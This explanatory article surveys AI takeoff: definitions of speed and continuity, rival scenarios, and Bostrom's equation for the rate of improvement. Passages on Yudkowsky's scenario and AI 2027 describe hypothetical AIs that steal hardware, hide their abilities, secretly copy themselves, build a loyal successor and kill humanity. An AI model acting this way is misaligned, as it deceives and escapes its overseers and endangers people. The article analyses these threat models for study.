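# AI takeoff: how fast, how smooth and how many actors

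## What is an AI takeoff, and how is it measured?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to superintelligence, together with the changes this brings to the world. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how long the transition would take, whether progress would be smooth or come in jumps, and whether one company or country would end up far ahead of the rest. They also define the terms differently, so two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may expect quite different futures, and someone who predicts a slow takeoff may expect the world to change sooner than someone who predicts a fast one.

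### Good's argument

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

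Good wrote in the paper's abstract that human survival depends on building this machine early, and he judged it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later retellings often drop this condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

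Good's argument needs a premise he left unstated, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy to get. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument step by step and called this premise the most crucial. He named it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

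If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation. Now suppose returns diminish, as in Chalmers's example, so that a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. The thesis could also fail if more intelligent systems are no better at designing their successors. Recursive self-improvement, the general name for AI doing part or all of the research that produces better AI, can therefore continue without an intelligence explosion.

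The argument also doesn't establish how fast machine intelligence would grow. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that at 2% a year it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. People who expect faster growth usually add another mechanism, such as the "speed explosion" Chalmers describes. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit inside four years. Physical limits would end the series well before that. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse.

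In this field, "timelines" refers to when advanced AI arrives, and "takeoff" refers to what happens afterwards. Good made a separate claim about each when he forecast a date and predicted an explosion. The date turned out to be wrong, but this doesn't affect his argument for the explosion.

People can hold any mixture of views on timelines and takeoff speed. A commenter under the forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gives a neat case. Imagine that simply enlarging AI systems works all the way to superintelligence, but that superintelligence needs 10^34 arithmetic operations of computing, and the first AI to transform the economy needs about a third of that. The world might wait decades for the transformative system and then only one more year for the superintelligent one. In practice the two questions may still be linked. *Short timelines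 and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short than if they are long. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.)

### Speed, continuity and number of actors

Takeoff speed is how long the transition takes. An estimate is meaningful only if it specifies the start and end points, and authors choose different ones.

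Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as one would have expected by extrapolating past progress. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast if the trend is steep. A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted, and people often state its size in years of normal progress gained at once. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous therefore depends on which trend one extrapolates. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A large acceleration may be unsurprising given that curve, but someone in 1750 who extrapolated only the previous fifty years of growth would have called the industrial revolution a discontinuity.

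The remaining dimension is the number of actors. A takeoff is unipolar if one actor holds the most capable AI during and after it, and multipolar if several actors of comparable power do. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long argument that was largely about this. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outstrip the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects, but he also expected it to be fast, and thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months.

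### Rival measures of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff by the time a system takes to go from roughly human level to "strong" superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives Bostrom's categories: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that the categories matter because different responses are feasible in each. For example, a legislature can act during a slow takeoff but can do very little during one that lasts a few hours. Bostrom also offers an equation for the rate of improvement, which divides the effort going into a system by the difficulty of improving it.

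Measuring takeoff from "human level" AI is difficult because AI systems overtake people at some tasks long before others, so there is no clear starting date. Tobias Baumann, who raised this objection, would instead track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. This avoids having to define human level, but the share is hard to measure. If competition pushes the price of AI down towards its cost, revenue will understate what AI contributes.

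In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of the whole economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. Even in a "slow" takeoff, then, the world economy grows between six and seven times as fast as it does today before it reaches the one-year doubling.

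AI Impacts applied the definition to estimates of world output reaching back into prehistory, looking for any period in which output doubled without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Estimates for those millennia are sparse, so neither case is strong evidence. The industrial revolution counts as a slow takeoff under this test.

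Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can give opposite results for the same events. In one imagined history, human workers produce a constant $100 trillion a year. Many narrow AI systems work alongside them, each good at a few jobs and none near human level overall, and the systems' combined output doubles every year.

| Year | Human output ($ trillion) | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | Growth on the year before |
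|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 180 | 29% |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | 260 | 44% |

Suppose world output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4 without doubling in any single year. At the start of year 5, a laboratory builds the first system that matches people at all intellectual work. Ten days later its successors are strongly superintelligent, and world output doubles over the following twelve months. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling began, but fast by Bostrom's, because it took only ten days to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The definitions give different results because Christiano's includes economic growth before human-level AI, while Bostrom's measures only the time after it.

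The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transformative, so output jumps only late. Christiano replied with a small model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which roughly doubled world output. Ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

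If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the takeoff is fast when measured by output. AI goes from an eighth of human output to ten eighths in a single year, which doubles the combined total, after adding only that first eighth over the previous four years. But the same takeoff could be slow when measured in calendar time. This would happen if human-level AI had already existed for thirty years by then, improving gradually though too expensive for wide use, and strong superintelligence came only at the end.

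Christiano does not expect reality to follow the simple model. Takeoff would be slower than the model predicts if people and AI produce more together than apart, and it may be faster if companies put their AI to work on AI research. In the same reply, he gave a 40 to 50% chance of a fast takeoff on the output definition, up from 30% originally, with almost all of that chance in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also conceded that the same takeoff could count as fast or slow depending on how one values AI research, which is a drawback in a definition meant to settle arguments.

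Takeoff can also be measured between other endpoints, depending on the purpose. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reviews a model by Tom Davidson, who measures the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He predicts this will take about three years. One commenter in the debate over the word "slow" cares most about the period between senior government officials realizing what is coming and a group of AI systems becoming able to take over the world if they wanted to. Governments would have to do most of their useful work in that period, however long the rest of the takeoff was.

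### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense does not necessarily leave people more time. Two hypothetical worlds could both reach superintelligence in 2045. In the fast-takeoff world, 2044 looks much like the years before it, with better software. The slow-takeoff world changes earlier, because weaker AI systems double world output between 2037 and 2041, with consequences for jobs, armies and governments. Christiano's disagreement with believers in fast takeoff is mostly about whether weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful kind appears.

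The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* tentatively argues that superintelligence might also come sooner in a slow takeoff. In a smooth takeoff, AI keeps contributing to the development of more AI, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end. Its author had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, and worries that policy makers will make the same mistake. The post recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

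Commenters found fault with those words too. Smooth progress can be over in a year, so "smooth" leaves out duration, which some of them care about most. "Soft" and "gradual" still suggest that ordinary people would have time to adjust. Any pair of opposites also hides how much speakers disagree, since one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. This last complaint seems right, and writers can easily address it by naming the two endpoints and giving a number, or at least a unit, as in "a months-long takeoff".

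### How the dimensions come apart

More precise terms help because speed, continuity and number of actors need not change together, and some of the less expected combinations have precedents.

A takeoff can be smooth and fast. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, a type of image-making AI. These networks produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. No project leapt ahead; each paper made minor improvements and used more computing power. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A takeoff can also be jumpy and slow. A laboratory might stumble on a method worth ten years of normal progress, but AI might then need another forty years to reach superintelligence.

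Smooth progress can leave power very unequal. Barnett gives the example of the rifle, which improved slightly each decade but still gave the nations that could manufacture it a large strategic advantage over others. The analogy is limited, because several European powers had rifles and none of them dominated the others. But it shows that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else, would not require a jump in the technology. A jump also need not produce a single winner, because the new method could leak within a week and let five laboratories make the same jump together.

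The speed of a takeoff and the number of actors can also vary independently. Several companies a few weeks apart could all go from human-level AI to superintelligence within a year without any of them gaining a large lead over the others. A slow takeoff could also have just one actor, if a government controlled the supply of advanced chips for thirty years and allowed only a single project to use them.

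The dimensions are still related in practice. If takeoff is very fast, AI will have little time to affect the economy before it far exceeds human ability, and rivals will have little time to catch up. A three-month lead matters little in a takeoff that lasts thirty years, but if takeoff lasts three months, the leader will have finished by the time the next project starts.

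## What are the main takeoff scenarios?

"Fast" and "slow" each cover several different stories about the future. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which maps disagreements about advanced AI as a network of linked hypotheses, tried to pull these stories apart in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. It replaces the choice between fast and slow with four questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work people do, or can quickly learn to:

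- Will AI speed up AI progress so much that capability rises almost vertically over a large range? MTAIR reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this.
- Will capability jump suddenly around the time such machines arrive, for reasons other than self-improvement?
- How fast will the economy grow once the technology has matured?
- Will many systems of comparable power exist, or only a few?

The answers can vary independently. An explosion could begin years after high-level machine intelligence arrives, after a period of slower growth. It could also happen without any single AI becoming more intelligent, if AI workers design and build so much better hardware that the number of AI workers explodes. A jump can happen without a feedback loop. MTAIR's example is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain. A copy that is 99% finished would presumably have far less than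 99% of the brain's abilities, so the last step could bring most of the gain.

### Yudkowsky's hard takeoff

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, begins with a single project whose AI is the first that can improve its own intelligence and use the gain to make further improvements. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware. Each round of improvement is short because the AI doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

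By the time these quick gains run out, the AI is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the proteins they send back to build molecular factories. The factories produce much faster processors and other advanced equipment. A rival that started seven days behind is now far behind in technology, and the leading AI can shut it down or restrict its growth.

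Protein folding has turned out to be a poor marker of takeoff. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, became good enough at predicting protein structures to start replacing laboratory methods, and no takeoff followed. Yudkowsky had offered protein folding only as an example of a problem a self-improving AI might solve as it became more capable.

The phrase "days to months", often used for how long this scenario takes, comes from Hanson. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces the passage, in which a small team and its AI overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of weeks or hours, but in a list of his positions that December he said that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument, and he allowed for some years of slower development before the critical point. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world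 would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

Speed is therefore less central to his scenario than the claim that one project gains far more than everyone else. Expectations about speed have also changed since 2008. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, but a takeoff lasting months remains possible.

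The public would get little warning. In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected the world economy to keep growing about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. He thought useful AI might exist before then, but that regulators and slow institutions would keep most of it from affecting the economy.

Yudkowsky also sketched how the last stage might go. A laboratory uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then sets the next version to work on itself. The results impress the staff, who give it ten times the computing power. Its successor is general enough to work out that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, running on stolen processors. He stressed that this was one of many possible routes and that his view did not depend on it.

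### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In this scenario, AI systems get steadily more useful, and businesses and governments put each generation to work. He argues against a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through rates like 30%.

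He does expect AI progress to speed up further AI progress. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him calling an intelligence explosion very likely and agreeing with the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

In a gradual takeoff, years of visible change would come before superintelligence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this would make it obvious that a revolution was under way before the situation became desperate. Developers could test AI systems slightly below human level and see how they respond, and governments would have time to get involved. But the process would also be muddled and hard to control, because it would run through the usual channels.

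In a reply under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano raised his odds of a fast takeoff but still put the chance of the most abrupt scenarios below 10%, depending on how one defines them.

### Hanson's distributed takeoff

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records Hanson's argument with Yudkowsky in late 2008 and its resumption on stage in June 2011. Hanson's scenario starts from economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, and every 900 years once they farmed. Output now doubles about every 15 years. Each change of era multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250.

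If the next change follows this pattern, Hanson expects the world economy to take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks, so his range is faster than his own figures imply.) If the change is as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold (about 20 doublings).

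He thought brain emulations were the most likely cause. The first might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy only thousands. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at most tasks, so once they were cheap enough, they would take over a wide range of human jobs at nearly the same time. The economy would then grow much faster because manufacturers can make machine workers far more quickly than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing also falls faster than the economy grows, and heavier use of computers would lead to more innovation in computing.

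In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that the economy could grow much faster without AI becoming more intelligent. He says factories can already double their physical capital in weeks or months, and that growth is slow because the supply of human workers grows slowly. If factories could make substitutes for almost all workers, output would rise in proportion to capital and the economy could double every month or so. He expects this phase to last only a year or so before something else changes.

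Many firms contribute to this growth. In Hanson's account, a capable AI needs many good software modules, and a team that improves one usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others benefit. Yudkowsky drew partly on Hanson when he described the opposite extreme to his own scenario. At that extreme, AIs are similar enough to exchange code and ideas, projects earn more by selling innovations than by hoarding them, and those that fall behind catch up cheaply. Most people would no longer earn a living from work, but the wealth of those who own land, or businesses that build and maintain machines, would grow about as fast as the economy.

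### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler questioned whether takeoff needs anything like a single artificial mind. In his scenario, developers automate research and engineering one task at a time. One system designs the structure of a neural network, another prepares its training data, and another tests the result. Some of these tools build other tools, and each new tool makes the next one easier to build.

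Together, these "comprehensive AI services" come to cover every kind of work at a level beyond human ability, including the development of new services. Somebody who wants a bridge can use systems that design it, check the design and plan the construction, and none of those systems has to pursue goals of its own in the wider world. Drexler says that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without a general-purpose agent, though he does not rule out that somebody could build one.

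### Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff with one winner

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a takeoff that is gradual, like Christiano's, but ends with one project dominant. AI improves without large jumps, the economy changes visibly, and several projects compete near the frontier. As AI takes on more of the research, all of them speed up. One is slightly ahead and keeps some of its discoveries secret. Eventually a lead of a few months is equivalent to decades of technological progress at earlier rates, and the leader uses it to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

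Kokotajlo meant this to show that a gradual takeoff could end with one winner, not that it must.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with far more dates than any earlier scenario. It opens in mid-2025, when AI agents can order a burrito but often fail, and more specialised agents are beginning to change programming and research. By late 2026 AI is replacing some junior programmers, and protesters march in Washington. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its best models.

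The takeoff itself fills the rest of 2027, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later summarised it, running from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The original story has four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the work of the best programmers in an AI company, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
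| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far exceed the best human AI researchers | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at every intellectual task | December 2027 |

OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next, so research speeds up at every stage. In the autumn, staff find evidence that the latest model is working against them, and someone leaks it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model while China is only months behind, and the story branches depending on what they choose.

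In the "race" ending, which the dates in the table follow, the company keeps using the suspect model. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, wins the trust of the government and the public, and reaches a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Around 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the suspect model down, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, but it does what its overseers want, so a very small group of people holds enormous power. The authors have since moved their expected dates later.

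### The scenarios side by side

The table compares the scenarios on four points. It leaves out MTAIR's question about the speed of economic growth and includes the question, from *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, of whether the world changes visibly before superintelligence.

| Scenario | Does the world change visibly beforehand? | Is there a self-accelerating loop? | Is there a jump? | Does one actor win? |
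|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Very little | Yes, within one AI | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes, output first doubles over four years | Yes, across the industry | No | Not by default |
| Hanson | Yes, and superintelligence isn't needed | Only for a few years, then fast steady growth | No, except perhaps with brain emulations | No |
| Drexler | Yes, one task at a time | Yes, spread over many services | No | Left open |
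| Kokotajlo (2019) | Yes | Yes | No | It can |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat, with lost jobs and protests | Yes, within the leading company | No, but a very steep climb | Largely, in both endings |

Some of these cells differ from the published comparisons. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* gives "No?" for whether Drexler's scenario includes an intelligence explosion, and notes that the services might collectively improve themselves. But Drexler's report presents the automation of AI research as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. The wiki page also says that Kokotajlo's row needs splitting because he has several scenarios in mind. *AI 2027* supports this, since the public sees much less change before superintelligence there than in his 2019 scenario.

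Hanson is the hardest to place. MTAIR's table lists him as expecting no intelligence explosion, which is correct under its definition but can make him sound sceptical about fast change. An economy that doubles every month is growing extraordinarily fast, but its growth rate isn't rising if the doubling time stays at a month. The qualification about brain emulations is Hanson's own. He accepts that they could bring a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works is of little use.

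### What the scenarios share

All six assume that AI can do the work of improving AI and that progress can then go faster than human researchers could manage alone. Even Hanson, who gives the research loop no special role, expects computers to improve faster when the workforce is largely computers.

One can also reject both assumptions, as in the scenario Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, so engineers could build a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would not be worth the cost. Millions of copies would get only slightly more done than one, and life would continue mostly as before for centuries. Milder sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but expect its effects to arrive slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, defend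 the view of AI as a "normal technology".

The outcome of each scenario also depends heavily on conditions early in the takeoff, but the conditions that matter differ. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the goals the AI has when it becomes able to protect them determine everything afterwards, and he notes that a hard takeoff could therefore be good or bad. In Hanson's, it matters who owns land and capital before wages collapse. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge because of one committee's decision.

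### Where they conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over the economy. Yudkowsky has said he would happily argue that world output will not complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, even if the one-year doubling happens when an AI consumes the solar system. A four-year doubling while AI was still well short of superintelligence would therefore be strong evidence against his view. In his reply under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano suggested watching the revenue from advanced AI. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transforms the world, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions by then, whether takeoff is slow will depend on how one values speculative investment in AI.

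This test could provide evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario years before superintelligence. Decisive evidence against Christiano's might come only when superintelligence arrives, because ordinary growth fits the early years of his scenario as well as Yudkowsky's.

The scenarios also disagree about where the feedback loop operates. Yudkowsky and *AI 2027* place it inside AI research at one project, Drexler across many tools, and Hanson across the whole economy. A sharp speed-up in AI capability while the supply of chips and the rest of the economy kept growing at their old rates would favour a loop inside AI research. Hanson's account would be favoured if capability sped up only as fast as the economy produced more computers and other capital. Drexler's would be favoured if the research were done by a collection of specialised tools that people direct, rather than by general agents that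 run whole projects themselves.

The natural test for a jump is whether a new system lands several years ahead of the trend. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would like to see more work on examples of large, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to performance. But the result could depend on the choice of measure. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hypothetical language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9% with more computing power, exactly on trend. At 99%, the model can write news articles and plan a day ahead; at 99.9%, it can plan a year ahead and run a company. There would be a huge jump in economic value but none in accuracy. A fair test would have to measure useful work, and the camps would have to agree on the trend line before the new system appeared.

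The last conflict is over who ends up with the most capable AI. In Hanson's scenario, leading projects keep selling access to their best systems and followers stay close. In Yudkowsky's, the gap widens abruptly once one project's AI can improve itself. Kokotajlo's is harder to test, because the gap measured in months could stay the same, or even shrink, while the gap in capabilities grows. An observer would need to track both gaps and know what the leading projects were using internally but had not released.

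## Can one equation describe every takeoff?

The takeoff scenarios differ over how much effort will go into improving AI and how hard each further improvement will be. Bostrom combined the two in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The equation is dI/dt = O/R, where dI/dt is the rate at which an AI system's intelligence grows. Optimisation power (O) is the effort spent on making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is the optimisation power needed for each further unit of intelligence. In invented units, if a project applies 100 units of effort a month and each extra point of intelligence takes 20 units, the system gains five points a month. Bostrom offers the equation as a qualitative guide and, as Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives no units for any of its terms.

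### Where effort and difficulty come from

Optimisation power comes from the project's own staff, the outside world and the system itself. The outside world contributes better chips and published research, for example. Most projects employ only a small fraction of the world's relevant talent, but a project may still supply most of the effort to improve its own system, since few outsiders work on it. Bostrom expects the contributions from staff and outsiders to grow once a system reaches roughly human level, because success attracts money and researchers.

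At first the system contributes little to its own improvement. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where it begins to contribute more than the project building it and the rest of the world combined. From then on, any gain in capability brings a roughly proportional increase in the effort going into the next gain.

Ordinary companies are far from crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making internet searches 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

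Recalcitrance depends on what developers are trying to improve. Bostrom considers three things:

- Algorithms could be very easy to improve if a single missing insight had been holding the system back. They could also seem harder to improve than they are. Suppose an AI uses whichever is better of its specialised methods and its general reasoning. Its general reasoning could improve for years with no visible effect, and overall performance would start climbing only once it overtook the specialised methods.
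- Content means the knowledge a system can draw on. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- Hardware is easy to add if the system starts small. A million dollars would multiply the computing power of a program that runs on one PC by thousands, but would do little for one that already fills a supercomputer.

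Bostrom concludes that recalcitrance could fall sharply around human level. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would probably have used the easy gains before then. For example, a system that reads quickly would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Large language models support this objection, since their developers train them on much of the internet's text from the start, using some of the world's largest computing clusters. Such gains also happen only once, so they can't sustain a long acceleration.

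### Four solutions

Solving the equation requires an assumption about how O and R change as intelligence rises. In each case below, intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year, so k = 0.1. In the last three cases, the system is past crossover and puts all its intelligence into improving itself.

| Assumption | Rate of change | Intelligence after t years | After 5 years | After 9 years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
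|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, constant recalcitrance | k | 1 + kt | 1.5 | 1.9 | 9,990 years |
| Effort proportional to I, constant recalcitrance | kI | e^(kt) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 69 years |
| Effort proportional to I, recalcitrance falls as 1/I | kI² | 1/(1 − kt) | 2 | 10 | Just under 10 years |
| Effort proportional to I, recalcitrance rises as I² | k/I | √(1 + 2kt) | 1.41 | 1.67 | 5 million years |

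When recalcitrance falls as 1/I, a more intelligent system works harder on a problem that has also become easier. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next fifteen months. Intelligence reaches infinity after a time of 1/(k × I₀), where I₀ is its starting level. In this example, that takes ten years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model is called singular growth. In reality, some limit would intervene first.

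All four curves look similar early on. After five years they have reached between 1.4 and 2, a difference that noisy test results could easily hide. But the time they take to grow a thousandfold ranges from ten years to five million years.

The last three cases belong to one family, in which effort is proportional to intelligence I and recalcitrance is proportional to I^p. If p is negative, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. If p is zero, it grows exponentially. If p is positive, it grows in proportion to t^(1/p) in the long run, which is a straight line when p = 1. Benthall uses a version of the linear case to argue against an intelligence explosion, and says Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence.

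This is unfair to Bostrom, who discusses diminishing returns and claims only that a fast takeoff could still happen with "slightly increasing" recalcitrance. The equation supports that claim. With p = 0.1, growing a thousandfold takes about 100 years instead of 69. But with p = 1 it takes 9,990 years, so the argument depends on how slight the increase is.

Exponential growth can also be too slow to count as an "explosion", as in Thorstad's example of 2% a year. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the much faster example of computing power, which grew about 60% a year for decades, or roughly ten-billion-fold in total. According to the post, this did not fundamentally change human existence.

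### Bostrom's 18-month example

Bostrom's illustration starts before crossover, when people apply a constant effort, c, and the system's capability, I, doubles every 18 months. That is roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-running exponential growth in computing power) once software improvements are included. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall in proportion to 1/I, so capability grows at a rate of cI. When the system's own effort, also set to I, is added to the human effort, the rate becomes (c + I) × I.

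At crossover the system contributes as much as the people do, so total effort is twice its original level. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The system grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and the curve reaches infinity 18 months after crossover.

All of this assumes that effort was constant beforehand. Bostrom admits in a note that investment in chip factories and the number of people in the industry both rose while Moore's law held, though he thinks software progress may make up the difference. *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration* questions the assumption more strongly, citing a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries whose costs fell exponentially. The study found that production usually doubled in less time than costs took to halve, which suggests that growing effort explains much of the progress.

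If effort had doubled every 18 months along with capability, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the equation would give exponential growth after crossover instead of a singularity. The record of capability would be the same in both cases, so we could distinguish them only with a separate record of effort.

### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky put forward a similar model in essays from 2008. He uses "optimisation" for any process that steers towards outcomes that chance would almost never produce, such as natural selection or human design. In his account, people have accumulated knowledge and tools for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the designer as well as the tools.

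Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the difference between a one-time increase and compound growth. A man hears about compound interest and buys a $10,000 bond. It pays him $500 a year, which he spends, so his income has gone up but nothing compounds. If he reinvested the payments at the same 5%, he would have about $115,000 after fifty years.

In Yudkowsky's mathematical example, engineers at the chip maker Intel make computers exponentially faster while their own brains run at constant speed, so computer speed after time t is e^t. If the engineers are instead programs running on the chips they design, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, the time they experience, y, passes at the rate dy/dt = e^y. If each doubling of computer speed takes them 18 months of experienced time, the speed reaches infinity after 26 calendar months.

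This is the same model as the one where recalcitrance falls as 1/I, because the engineers' speed is s = e^y, and differentiating it gives ds/dt = s². Sammy Martin (2020) noticed this connection in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, observing that Bostrom's solution is the derivative of Yudkowsky's.

One objection is that people have used computers to design better computers for decades without an explosion. Hanson raised the related case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned a set of tools that would help its makers build better tools. Yudkowsky replied that improvements compound only to the extent that people can reinvest them. A computer may make an office worker far more productive, but the gain does not compound unless that work produces better computers.

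In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky turned this into a research programme on the returns from reinvested cognitive work. He proposed that each side of the debate write down its curve for those returns and state which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. His proposed evidence included the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. The equation would become testable because people would have to commit to a particular recalcitrance curve.

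### Martin's model of gradual self-improvement

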